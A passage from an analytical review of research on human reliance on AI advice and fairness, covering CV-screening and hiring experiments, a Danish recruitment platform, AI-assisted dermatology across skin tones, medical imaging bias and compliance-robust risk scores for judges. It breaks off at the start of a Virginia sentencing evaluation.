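Peng and colleagues suggest that participants followed the word-count model because its reasoning is easier to understand. It links particular words to particular jobs, as a person skimming a biography might, while a neural network's reasoning is opaque. They also wonder whether opaque advice makes people reflect more on their own choices. They advise against choosing an opaque model to encourage such reflection, and propose asking people to justify their decisions instead.

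The experiment did not test this explanation. Participants saw only the recommendations, without confidence levels or reasons, and did not know which kind of model they were using. They had to infer anything they understood about the model from its picks. This is possible, since a wrong pick by the word-count model may look sensible because it contains obvious words such as "surgical". But nobody measured how sensible the picks looked to participants or asked them how well they understood the picks.

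Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, came closer to a test by keeping the recommendations the same and changing only the explanation. They asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. A third of the participants saw only the recommendation. Another third also saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research" and "students", and the last third also saw highlighted words related to gender, such as "husband" and "wife". The highlights came from two real models that used different vocabularies but whose recommendations matched on all 14 biographies.

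The advice was equally accurate overall for women and men, with four of seven recommendations correct for each group. All three errors for women mislabeled a professor as a teacher, and all three for men mislabeled a teacher as a professor. This experiment tested stereotyped errors at equal accuracy, whereas the word-count and neural models found qualified women and men at different rates.

Highlighting did not improve people's decisions. They were right 59.5% of the time without it, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted, and the differences were not significant. Participants who saw gendered words rated the model's fairness at an average of 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.5 among those who saw job-related words. They were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation, according to the McCombs School of Business' summary of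 the research, *When Should Humans Override AI?* Across both groups, people who rated the model least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who rated it most fair overrode 31%. Even with the extra overrides, people rejected right and wrong advice in about the same proportions as before.

Highlighting still changed the gender gap in errors. Without it, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers but only 21.9% of the men, a gap of about 19 points. Highlighting gendered words halved the gap to 9.7 points, because participants mistook fewer of the women and more of the men for teachers. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap, along with the gender gap in teachers mistaken for professors.

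These results give the trust explanation only limited support. If understanding a model were enough to make people follow it, both kinds of highlighting should have reduced overrides. Highlighting gendered words increased them, because participants saw how the model worked and disliked it. Highlighting job-related words may have made people slightly less likely to correct wrong advice than giving no explanation, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. People seem to follow advice when the visible reasons look acceptable, even though the advice may still be biased. Schoeffer and colleagues note that developers can design explanations that hide a model's use of sensitive information, which could lead people to accept advice they would otherwise question.

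Explaining a model's fairness directly has not clearly solved the problem either. In the parole experiment from *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, these explanations did not make participants significantly less likely to accept wrong advice.

### Advice that favours one group

A model with unequal accuracy misses more of the qualified candidates in one group than in another. This differs from a built-in preference, which leads a model to rank one group's candidates higher even when everyone is equally qualified. Such a preference can exist even when there is no correct answer.

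The two can be hard to distinguish in practice. The neural model in the 2019 experiment identified a smaller share of female surgeons than of male surgeons, but a larger share of female physicians than of male physicians. It might have recognized some biographies better than others, but a model that leaned towards "physician" for women and "surgeon" for men whenever a biography was ambiguous would produce the same pattern. Peng and colleagues tested unequal true positive rates, whatever their cause.

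In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a built-in racial preference on its own by simulating an AI system that recommended candidates by race. They recruited 575 people to screen CVs with it, and 528 gave usable data. Each participant read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Names and membership of student and ethnic associations indicated race. All four were men with work histories that other people had rated as similarly strong. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention.

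Participants had to choose three people, so they had to favour one side, picking either two white candidates and one other, or the reverse. They did this once without advice and then three more times, with balanced, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers set the moderate level by measuring how often three real language models favoured white candidates when ranking such CVs. In the severe condition, the system recommended only the two candidates from one side.

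These are the results for high-status jobs, such as computer systems analyst:

| Recommendations | Advice favoured white candidates | People favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-white | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately anti-white | 26% | 25% |
| Severely pro-white | 100% | 90% |
| Severely anti-white | 0% | 9% |

People had no overall racial preference when they worked alone or with balanced advice. With moderately biased advice, they reproduced its bias almost exactly. The often-quoted finding that people followed biased advice up to 90% of the time comes from tests with severely biased advice. But *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) attributes the 90% figure to moderately biased advice, which people followed about 75% of the time.

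Participants always chose at least one person from each group, so a rate of 90% does not mean that white candidates were nine times as likely to get an interview. If participants picked both white candidates and one of the others in 90% of trials, and one white candidate and both of the others in the rest, each white candidate had a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others had a 55% chance. In the moderate condition, the chances were about 88% and 63%.

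Participants who thought little of the advice were less influenced by it, but it still affected their choices. When severe advice went against white candidates for high-status jobs, participants who rated its quality as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than participants without advice. People who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by an average of 4 points when severe advice matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice familiar biases more easily.

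Half the participants took an implicit association test before screening the CVs. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use it in training. Taking it first shifted choices away from stereotypes by about 13 points in several comparisons. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. Test scores did not predict people's choices, so if the test helped, it was probably by reminding people of the stereotypes.

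Because the candidates were equally qualified, differences in qualifications could not explain participants' preferences. But this probably also made people more willing to follow the advice, since a participant with no reason to choose one strong candidate over another could use the recommendation to break the tie without passing over a better one. People might resist biased advice more when one candidate is visibly better. There was also no correct choice among the four, so the experiment cannot show whether the advice would make decisions less accurate for one group.

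### Professionals who mostly ignored the advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission, found much weaker reliance in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals, recruited in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

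About a third of the professionals worked without a model. Another third used a model the researchers called fair, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a model that included both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Participants with a model saw how much weight it gave each characteristic, and the researchers warned those using the second model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

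The warning did not appear to change how much participants relied on the model. They followed the discriminatory model as much as the fair one, but relied little on either. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most participants would have earned more by always following the model's advice.

Even this weak reliance changed who the professionals chose. Those working alone somewhat favoured women, those with the fair model showed no gender preference, and those with the discriminatory model favoured men. The professionals' stated preferences for types of applicant affected their choices equally in all three conditions.

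The discriminatory model was also more accurate on the researchers' data, at about 91% against 85% in hiring. A preference can therefore raise a model's measured accuracy when a characteristic such as gender predicts performance in the data. Gaudeul and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for women and men, so their experiment tests the effect of a preference but not the effect of unequal accuracy.

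Several differences could explain why these professionals resisted advice that the CV screeners followed closely. The professionals had experience in the field and had stated their own priorities just before choosing, and their applicants differed in education, income and interview scores. In both experiments, though, people's choices shifted toward the preference in the advice, and neither group reliably corrected for it.

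Models in current use can have such preferences even if nobody designed them to. Kitahara and Yamaguchi asked six small, freely downloadable language models to rate how well a job suited candidates with identical qualifications. When the advertisement used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", the models gave women lower scores than men. When it used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", they gave lower scores to candidates who were not white. The researchers did not test whether recruiters would follow these scores.

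### A recruitment platform in Denmark

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied recruiters doing their normal work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023, a model has shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates before they begin. They can look through the list and then search for more people, or skip it and search by hand. The data cover 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025, for which recruiters contacted candidates about 1.35 million times. Kaya works at Jobindex.

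The researchers measured the ratio of women's to men's chances of being contacted, among people with CVs in the database. A ratio of 1 means equal chances. For the model working alone, they assumed that recruiters would automatically contact its highest-ranked candidates for each vacancy, up to the number the recruiters actually contacted.

| Method | Ratio of women's chance to men's | Vacancies |
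|---|---|---|
| Manual search only | 0.813 | 21,695 |
| Model's top candidates, contacted automatically | 0.699 | 58,765 |
| Model's list, then manual search | 0.854 | 37,070 |

The combined method came closest to equal chances, even though the model on its own was the least balanced. Only the automatic method had a ratio below 0.8, which US employment guidelines treat as a warning sign. Danish law does not use that threshold.

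Among candidates whom recruiters contacted from the model's list, the ratio was 0.791, so they had chosen a more balanced group than the model's own top candidates. Among those they then found by hand, it was 0.876, higher than for recruiters who had skipped the list. Kaya and Bogers conclude that combining the list with manual search has a greater effect than the two would have separately, and suggest that seeing the list may influence the searches that follow.

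The second stage may have a simpler explanation. If men are overrepresented among the candidates recruiters have already contacted from the list, some of the men they would otherwise have found by hand are no longer available to add. Their later searches would then produce relatively more women even if the list did not affect how they judged candidates. Deliberate balancing is also less plausible because Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from recruiters, although other details in a CV can suggest gender.

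A larger problem is that recruiters decided for themselves when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the two groups of vacancies differed from the start. The ratio among the model's top candidates was 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters used the list, and the published averages imply that it was about 0.68 where they didn't. That difference of 0.03 existed before recruiters chose any candidates, and it makes up most of the 0.041 difference between the combined method and manual search. (The paper's text gives the second difference as 0.063, which doesn't match its own table.) Randomly assigning vacancies to recruiters with and without the list would show whether the list itself helped.

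The better-supported finding is that recruiters corrected part of the model's imbalance when they worked from its list. The ratio rose from 0.710 among the model's top candidates to 0.791 among the people recruiters contacted from the list. Both figures come from the same vacancies, so the recruiters' choice of vacancies does not explain the difference. In the CV-screening experiment, by contrast, people given moderately biased advice reproduced the bias almost exactly. They were choosing between equally strong candidates for three places, whereas Jobindex's recruiters had real differences between candidates to go on and could contact about 23 people per vacancy.

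The ratio compares women's and men's chances of being contacted across the whole database, so it reflects qualifications and the mix of vacancies as well as any preference. It cannot show whether the right people were contacted. Women's chance of contact was 0.59 times men's among electricians and 1.39 times men's in executive management. Men had the higher chance in 85% of the 87 job categories, so the mix of vacancies alone cannot explain the overall imbalance.

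Jobindex does not learn who gets hired, so the closest thing to a measure of quality is whether candidates reply with interest. This had almost no relationship with gender balance (a correlation of 0.07), which suggests that more balanced lists did not attract less interest. The data do not show whether the model was less accurate for women, or whether recruiters matched women to suitable jobs more accurately when they used it.

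## Diagnosing skin disease with a model that is equally accurate across skin tones

A model that is equally accurate for every group can still widen the gap in how accurately physicians diagnose them. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, gave physicians a model that was about as accurate on dark skin as on light skin. Physicians made better diagnoses with it, but primary-care physicians improved less on dark skin, where they had already been less accurate.

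### How the experiment worked

The participants included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians, from 39 countries. They diagnosed photographs on a website, much as they might when a patient sends a picture through a clinic's messaging system. The 364 photographs covered 46 diseases, but 78% showed one of eight main diseases, such as eczema, Lyme disease, secondary syphilis and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer. The researchers chose these eight partly because dermatologists expected accuracy to differ most by skin tone for them, so the gaps in accuracy may be larger than in dermatology as a whole.

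Groh and colleagues used the six-type Fitzpatrick scale to classify skin tone, counting types 1 to 4 as light and types 5 and 6 as dark. About a third of the photographs showed dark skin.

For each photograph, physicians typed up to three diagnoses, with the most likely first. If the model's answer differed from theirs, the site showed it to them, and they could make it their first choice, add it to their list or ignore it. Afterwards the site revealed the correct diagnosis. Physicians knew that the model made mistakes, but not how many.

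The site assigned each physician at random to one of two models. The first was a real neural network that classified each photograph as one of the eight main diseases or as "other". It was right on 47% of all the photographs. Among photographs of the eight main diseases, it was right on 58% of those showing dark skin and 56% of those showing light skin. The researchers made the second model to imitate a better future system, by replacing 65% of the first model's wrong answers with right ones. This raised accuracy to 84% overall and, for the main diseases, to 82% on dark skin and 84% on light skin.

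### Better diagnoses and a wider gap

The main results come from 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians who assessed at least ten photographs and recognized an easy picture of acne. Without advice, physicians' first-choice diagnoses were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The gap was five points for dermatologists and three for primary-care physicians.

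The table shows how the 47% model changed physicians' accuracy on the eight main diseases.

| | First choice, alone | First choice, with model | Anywhere on list, alone | Anywhere on list, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 27% | 36% | 37% | 60% |
| Primary-care physicians | 13% | 22% | 17% | 47% |

The lists improved much more than the first choices, partly because a physician could add the model's suggestion as a fourth diagnosis. When the suggestion replaced the third diagnosis instead, the lists were nearly as accurate, at 59% and 46%. The 84%-accurate model raised first-choice accuracy by about eight percentage points more than the 47%-accurate model did. Primary-care physicians using the more accurate model were four points more accurate than dermatologists working alone.

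The 47% model widened the skin-tone gap in the accuracy of primary-care physicians' first-choice diagnoses by five percentage points (P = 0.008). The 95% confidence interval implied by that P value is roughly 1 to 9 points, so the widening is fairly well established, but its size is uncertain. The gap in the accuracy of their full lists of diagnoses also widened by five points, though the evidence for this is weaker (P = 0.048).

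If primary-care physicians gained nine points on average, and five points more on light skin than on dark, their accuracy would have risen by roughly 11 points on light skin, from about 14% to 25%, and by roughly 6 points on dark skin, from about 11% to 17%. The model would therefore have improved diagnoses for patients with dark skin but left them further behind patients with light skin.

Groh and colleagues did not find that the advice significantly widened the gap for dermatologists. Its effect on the gap in first choices was about four points more favourable for dermatologists than for primary-care physicians, but that difference could easily be chance (P = 0.227). For the full lists, the difference was eight points (P = 0.034). The experiment therefore gives only moderate evidence that specialists and generalists responded differently.

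### How equal accuracy can still widen a gap

The gain formula subtracts the number of correct answers people lose because of an aid from the number of errors the aid corrects. It suits this experiment well because the buttons only let physicians keep their own diagnoses or adopt the model's.

A model that is equally accurate for two groups can still improve decisions more for one of them if its errors overlap with people's errors to different degrees. Suppose people are 60% accurate and the model is 70% accurate for both groups, with the same switching rates as in the earlier examples (50% for right advice and 30% for wrong advice). In the first group, people's errors and the model's are independent, and accuracy rises by 8.6 percentage points. In the second, the model is right about every case people already get right, so it can correct errors in only 10% of cases, and accuracy rises by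 5 points, 3.6 fewer than in the first group.

In the skin experiment, the model and the physicians probably diagnosed some of the same photographs correctly. Specialists who reviewed the photographs the model got right found that many showed classic presentations of a disease, and most of the photographs that physicians diagnosed best did too. Nobody has reported whether this overlap was greater for dark skin.

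Differences in reliance can have a larger effect. The next table applies the formula to figures close to those for primary-care physicians. In this example, physicians alone correctly diagnose 14% of cases on light skin and 11% on dark skin, while the model correctly diagnoses 57% on both. On light skin, physicians adopt 23% of the suggestions that would correct an error, and give up 10% of their correct diagnoses when the model is wrong, so their accuracy rises by 10.7 percentage points. The rows differ in how physicians rely on the model for dark skin.

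| Assumption about dark skin | Gain on dark skin (points) | Change in the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same reliance, independent errors | 11.2 | −0.5 |
| Same reliance, as much overlap as possible | 10.6 | +0.1 |
| Physicians give up every correct diagnosis when the model is wrong | 6.9 | +3.7 |
| Physicians adopt 12% of right suggestions instead of 23% | 5.6 | +5.1 |

If physicians relied on the model equally for light and dark skin, and their errors were independent of the model's, the gap in their accuracy would shrink slightly, because they make more errors on dark skin for the model to correct. The overlap between the model's correct answers and the physicians' matters little here because physicians are so rarely right.

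Wrong advice is also an unlikely cause. When the model was wrong, primary-care physicians replaced a correct first choice with its suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases, so they could not have lost many correct diagnoses on dark skin this way. The assumption that best fits the observed widening is that they were about half as likely to adopt a correct suggestion as their first choice when the patient had dark skin. This is an inference from averages, and the confidence interval is wide enough that the difference in reliance could be smaller.

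### Why generalists might gain less on dark skin

Groh and colleagues suggest that the model prompted physicians to consider diagnoses they could not rule out, and that generalists know less about which ones they can rule out on dark skin. Many of these diseases look different on different skin tones. The Lyme disease rash, for example, is typically a red or pink bullseye on light skin but may look brown, black or purple on darker skin.

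Some results support the idea that generalists know less about dark skin. Two-thirds of primary-care physicians said they had too little training in diagnosing non-white patients, compared with one-third of dermatologists. Primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients included the right diagnosis on their lists seven percentage points less often for dark skin than for light skin.

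The experiment did not test the rest of the explanation, and the results for the full lists fit it poorly. If physicians had more trouble ruling out the model's suggestions on dark skin, they should have added more of them to their lists, including correct ones. Primary-care physicians' lists should then have improved more on dark skin, but they improved less. This could be because the model's correct suggestions were more often already on their lists for dark skin. If not, the physicians must have added correct suggestions less often for dark skin.

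A modified explanation would fit better. Generalists who are unsure how a disease looks on dark skin may fail to recognize that a suggestion is right, and keep their own first diagnosis because they cannot rule that diagnosis out. To test this, researchers could compare how often physicians adopted right and wrong suggestions for each skin tone. Groh and colleagues have made the experiment's data available, so another team could attempt this without recruiting more physicians.

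### The order of the buttons

The site also varied the order of the three buttons at random. Half the participants saw "Update my top prediction" at the top and "Keep my differential" at the bottom, and the other half saw the reverse. (A differential is a list of possible diagnoses.)

The order of the buttons had no significant effect on whether physicians used a suggestion, but it changed where they put it. When the button for updating the top prediction was at the bottom, physicians pressed it nine percentage points less often and instead added the suggestion lower on the list. Their first choice was correct less often than with the other order, by 12 percentage points for dermatologists and 7 for primary-care physicians.

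These differences are about as large as the average benefit of the 47% model. A physician who adds the right diagnosis in fourth place has taken the advice but is still wrong by first-choice accuracy. That measure therefore partly reflects how people record their opinions. Groh and colleagues found no significant evidence that button order changed the effect of skin tone.

### What a photograph leaves out

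For each case, the physicians saw a single photograph and no medical history. They could not examine the patient, change the lighting or ask how long a rash had lasted. Groh and colleagues give this as one reason even dermatologists put the right disease first only 27% of the time. With more information, physicians might reject more incorrect suggestions or recognize more correct ones.

The photographs came from textbooks, online atlases and search engines rather than a series of real patients. Dermatologists checked the diagnoses by eye, so some labels could be wrong.

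Primary-care physicians could make up for some of their lower accuracy by referring patients to a dermatologist. Before seeing any advice, they said they would refer 28% of cases, and they were 4.4 percentage points more likely to do so when the patient had dark skin. But both kinds of physician were less likely to order a biopsy for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, which can be fatal, when the patient had dark skin.

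### A more accurate model and a smaller gap

A later experiment by Xu, Hu and colleagues, including Groh, had a more encouraging result. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025) tested models that the team had trained to perform similarly across skin tones. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

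In one part of the study, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary-care physicians named the disease in each photograph. Most of the physicians' photographs showed one of four diseases that physicians tend to diagnose less accurately on dark skin. Each participant judged 12 photographs, half of light skin and half of dark skin. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on about 83% of those shown to the public and was expected to be right on 79% of those shown to the physicians.

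| Participants | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with model | Gap alone (points) | Gap with model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 69.7% | 75.8% | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Primary-care physicians | 11.5% | 33.0% | 4.6 | 2.9 |

The gap narrowed in both parts, but the evidence for this is weak. For physicians using the model, the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −1.8 to 7.6 points, which includes their original gap of 4.6 points. For the public, the gap was statistically significant without the model but not with it. This does not show that the change was significant, and Xu and colleagues did not report a test of it.

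Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article, links the smaller gap to the "fairness-constrained" training. No group in the experiment used a model without that training, so the results cannot show that the training was responsible. The accuracy of the physicians' model also differed by 5.6 points between skin tones in the researchers' own tests.

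Members of the public followed the model even when it was wrong. When a language model explained the advice in words, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points if the advice was right and fell by 21.1 points if it was wrong. Wrong advice hardly affected the physicians. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, and medical students did rely on the model more in the same task. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time on their own, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much.

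Xu and colleagues propose that a model's effect on the gap depends on its accuracy. They report that in the earlier experiment, too, the gap shrank for primary-care physicians who used the 84% model and grew for those who used the 47% model. This comparison is valuable because the physicians were randomly assigned to the models.

However, the model's accuracy alone does not explain the reversal. If primary-care physicians had kept adopting 23% of correct suggestions for light skin and 12% for dark skin, a model that was 84% accurate on both would have widened the gap by 7.6 points, because it would have given them more correct suggestions for dark skin that they did not adopt. The gap shrank instead, so their reliance on the model must also have changed.

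There is some evidence that physicians trusted the more accurate model more. The two models gave identical answers on 236 photographs. Primary-care physicians changed their lists of diagnoses in 54% of these cases if they had the model that was 47% accurate, and in 61% if they had the one that was 84% accurate. They had evidently learned from the feedback how far to trust their model. If the extra trust was greatest for dark skin, where they were least sure of themselves, that would explain why the gap shrank, but neither study reports whether it was. In a clinic, physicians seldom find out quickly whether a suggestion was right, so they might not come to trust a better model as much.

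### Results by race and sex

A few other studies of assisted clinicians report results by race or sex, and in these studies the gap between groups hardly changed. In an earlier Google study, *Race- and Ethnicity-Stratified Analysis of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool* (2022), Way, Gupta and colleagues asked 20 primary-care physicians and 20 nurse practitioners to diagnose 1,047 past skin cases. Each clinician saw each case once, randomly either with or without the tool. A diagnosis counted as correct if it agreed with that of a panel of dermatologists.

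The tool agreed with the panel in 67% of cases for Black patients and white patients, and in 59% to 62% for the other groups. It raised the physicians' agreement with the panel from 48% to 58% and the nurse practitioners' from 46% to 58%. The difference in agreement between the racial or ethnic groups with the highest and lowest rates rose from 5.3 to 6.6 points for the physicians and from 5.2 to 6.0 points for the nurse practitioners. These increases are small, and chance tends to inflate such differences, as it does the maxROR.

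Clinicians were most accurate on Black patients' cases both with and without the tool, though the differences from other groups were small. This is consistent with the skin-tone experiment because race is only a loose guide to skin tone, and these cases covered 120 conditions, while the experiment concentrated on eight that dermatologists expected to be harder to diagnose on dark skin.

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed fifty physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. Half saw a white man and the other half a Black woman, with the same script and medical facts. The physicians answered four questions about risk and treatment, then could revise each answer after seeing advice from the language model GPT-4.

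Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, so the difference went from 16 to 15 points. For the first two questions, the advice was identical for both patients, so the trial tested fairly directly whether physicians follow the same advice differently for different patients. They showed no sign of doing so. But with one case and 25 physicians per patient, the trial could have missed a moderate difference. It also changed race and sex together, so it cannot separate their effects.

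*Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 16 studies that compare how accurately physicians or medical students diagnose disease on light and darker skin, found by searching two medical databases in June 2026. Only the experiment by Groh and colleagues tested AI assistance. Eleven of the 16 studies found lower accuracy on darker skin, three found higher accuracy and two found no significant difference. None of the 16 took place where most patients have darker skin, so it is hard to know how much of the gap comes from physicians' lack of practice with darker skin.

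### Gaps in the model alone

Most research on fairness in medical AI tests the model without a clinician. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) reviewed 467 papers in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*. Of these, 435 used measures of fairness between groups, and about four-fifths of those compared the model's performance on each group. The reviewers found little work that involved clinicians in making AI fairer.

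Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a model trained on chest X-rays and their written reports, in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They compared its errors on 666 reliably labelled images with those of three radiologists who had read the same images separately. For each disease, they measured how much more often the model or the radiologists missed it in one demographic group than in another.

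The model's overall accuracy roughly matched or exceeded the radiologists', but it varied more by sex, age and race than theirs did for all three findings in the main comparison. The widest gaps tended to be between groups defined by more than one of these traits, such as white men and Black women. In a larger collection of X-rays from Boston, the model was more likely to wrongly classify patients as healthy if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40.

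The study shows that replacing radiologists with this model could make care less equal. The radiologists never saw the model's answers, so the study does not show what would happen if they used it as an aid. The outcome would depend on which cases the radiologists and the model each miss, and on what radiologists do when they disagree with the model.

Suppose radiologists working alone miss a disease in 20% of the patients who have it, whether those patients are Black or white. A model misses it in 30% of the Black patients and 15% of the white patients. When the model finds disease that a radiologist has missed, the radiologist accepts the finding half the time. When the model misses disease that the radiologist has found, the radiologist drops the finding 10% of the time.

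| How radiologists use the model | Missed, Black patients | Missed, white patients | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described, with independent errors | 15.4% | 12.7% | 2.7 |
| As described, but in Black patients the model also misses every case the radiologist misses | 21.0% | 12.7% | 8.3 |
| They always follow the model | 30.0% | 15.0% | 15.0 |

The same gap in model accuracy can produce a gap of 2.7 to 15 points in the decisions people make with it. In the first row, the model helps both groups, but it helps white patients more. In the second, it leaves Black patients slightly worse off. A hospital cannot learn which situation it is in by measuring only the model.

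It also matters whether a model shows a score or a yes-or-no answer. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) examines 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. Within each hospital, none of the models differed significantly by race in how well it ranked patients with a finding above those without it. But when a single threshold turned the scores into yes-or-no answers, false alarm rates differed significantly by race for 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. At the first hospital, the typical difference was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. A radiologist who sees only the yes-or-no answer therefore gets more false alarms for some racial groups than for others. One who sees the score might be able to allow for this difference, but the study did not test how people would use either form of output.

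Studies of breast cancer screening come closer to clinical practice, but many do not test AI as an aid to human readers. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* used 306,839 past British mammograms to simulate replacing the second of two human readers with an AI system. For every ethnic group, the simulated process did at least as well as two human readers, within a set margin, on the study's measures. The AI read the mammograms independently, so the results do not show how its advice would change a radiologist's judgment.

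In *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026) studied a system in routine use in the United States, where a single radiologist normally reads each scan. The study covered 208,891 scans read with the system, according to The ASCO Post's *Large AI Breast Cancer Screening Trial Increases Detection Rate*. The researchers, most of whom work for DeepHealth, the company behind the system, describe its effect as equitable. A study like this is large enough to detect small differences between groups, but the number of cancers found per thousand women depends on how common cancer is in each group and on how many cancers the radiologists miss. To measure the gap in missed cancers, researchers would also need to follow the women whose scans looked clear.

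## Judges who follow some recommendations and not others

In many American courts, judges see a *risk score*, an estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. They can ignore the score, and if they follow it more often for one group than for another, this selective compliance can widen the gap between the groups. Ge and colleagues ask whether developers can design advice that doesn't widen the gap even when judges follow it selectively. The primary-care physicians who seemed to adopt fewer correct suggestions for dark skin may be a medical example of selective compliance.

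### How equal advice widens a gap

Suppose two groups each contain 100 defendants who qualify for probation, because they would not reoffend if a judge kept them out of jail. Working alone, the judge approves 60 of group A and 50 of group B. A model recommends probation for 80 in each group, so it meets equality of opportunity. The result depends on whose recommendations the judge follows:

| Judge follows the model for | Approved, A | Approved, B | Gap (A minus B) |
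|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Group A only | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Group B only | 60 | 80 | −20 |
| Both groups | 80 | 80 | 0 |

A judge who follows the model for both groups closes the gap, while one who follows it only for group A widens it from 10 to 30. Nobody in group B loses probation in the second case, but all 20 extra approvals go to group A.

The judge may not intend this. For example, following the model only for defendants who have a job would also favour group A if more of its members have one.

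### Advice that cannot widen the gap

Ge and colleagues call a model *compliance-robustly fair* if, whichever of its recommendations the judge follows, the gap between groups is no wider than it would be if the judge decided alone. They prove that such a model must meet three conditions. Here, group A is the group the judge already favours.

- For every type of defendant in group A, the model recommends approval no more often than the judge already gives it.
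- For every type of defendant in group B, the model recommends approval at least as often as the judge already gives it.
- The model's own gap is no wider than the judge's.

In the example, the model must recommend at most 60 approvals for group A and at least 50 for group B, with a gap of at most 10. Recommending 80 for each group breaks the limit for group A. Recommending 60 for each stays within the limits, because the gap is either 10 or 0 whatever the judge does.

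The conditions cover every type of defendant because a judge may follow the advice for only some types. Suppose group B has 100 qualified defendants, of whom 50 are first-time offenders and 50 are repeat offenders. Without the model, the judge approves 40 of the first-time offenders and 10 of the repeat offenders. The model recommends approving 30 first-time offenders and 40 repeat offenders, so following all its recommendations would raise group B's approvals from 50 to 70. But if the judge follows it only for first-time offenders in group B, approvals will fall to 30 + 10 = 40, and the gap between the groups will grow from 10 to 20.

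The guarantee also covers judges who follow advice at random, or who settle on something between their own view and the model's. It depends on knowing how each judge decides without the model, which developers have to estimate from past cases. If those estimates are wrong by up to 2 percentage points, the gap could widen by as much as 8.

### What the guarantee costs

A model that copies the judge always passes the test, but it is useless as advice. If the judge already treats the groups equally, no other model can pass, because any other recommendation could lead to unequal treatment. If the judge treats them unequally, Ge and colleagues prove that a more accurate model can pass whenever the judge is too generous to some type of defendant in group A or too strict with some type in group B.

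The guarantee can rule out a lot of useful advice. In the probation example, the judge alone approves 110 of the 200 qualified defendants. The equal model would raise this to 160 if the judge always followed it. A compliance-robust model could reach only 130, with 60 from group A and 70 from group B, because it cannot correct the judge's excessive strictness towards group A. It protects group B's relative position, but qualified people in group A miss approvals they could otherwise have received.

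A compliance-robust model may also look unfair on its own. Ge and colleagues prove this with an artificial case in which nothing is known about people except their group. In one version, 90% of group A and 10% of group B qualify. The last column gives the average squared difference between the chance of approval and the right answer, so lower is better.

| | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B | Gap (points) | Error |
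|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 90% | 5% | 85 | 0.091 |
| Most accurate model | 90% | 10% | 80 | 0.090 |
| Best model with equal rates | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.250 |

The most accurate model is compliance-robust and slightly more accurate than the judge, despite its 80-point gap. Every model with equal rates is much less accurate than the judge. So no model can be compliance-robust, have equal rates on its own, and be at least as accurate as the judge. All three would be possible if the most accurate predictions happened to be equal across groups, but Ge and colleagues consider that unlikely in practice. They conclude that developers who want people's final decisions to be both fairer and more accurate may have to accept a model that is unfair on its own.

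This conclusion uses the judge's existing gap as the benchmark, so a promise that the gap won't grow will not satisfy someone who thinks 85 points is already unacceptable. A practical difficulty is that the recommendations depend on the defendant's race and the particular judge's habits, so the advice could differ for two defendants with identical records.

### An evaluation with 170 judges

Ge and colleagues tested their method on sentencing records from Virginia, which introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, fraud and theft offences in July 2002. The score identified low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison or jail. The evaluation covered 170 judges, but only part of it used what they actually did:

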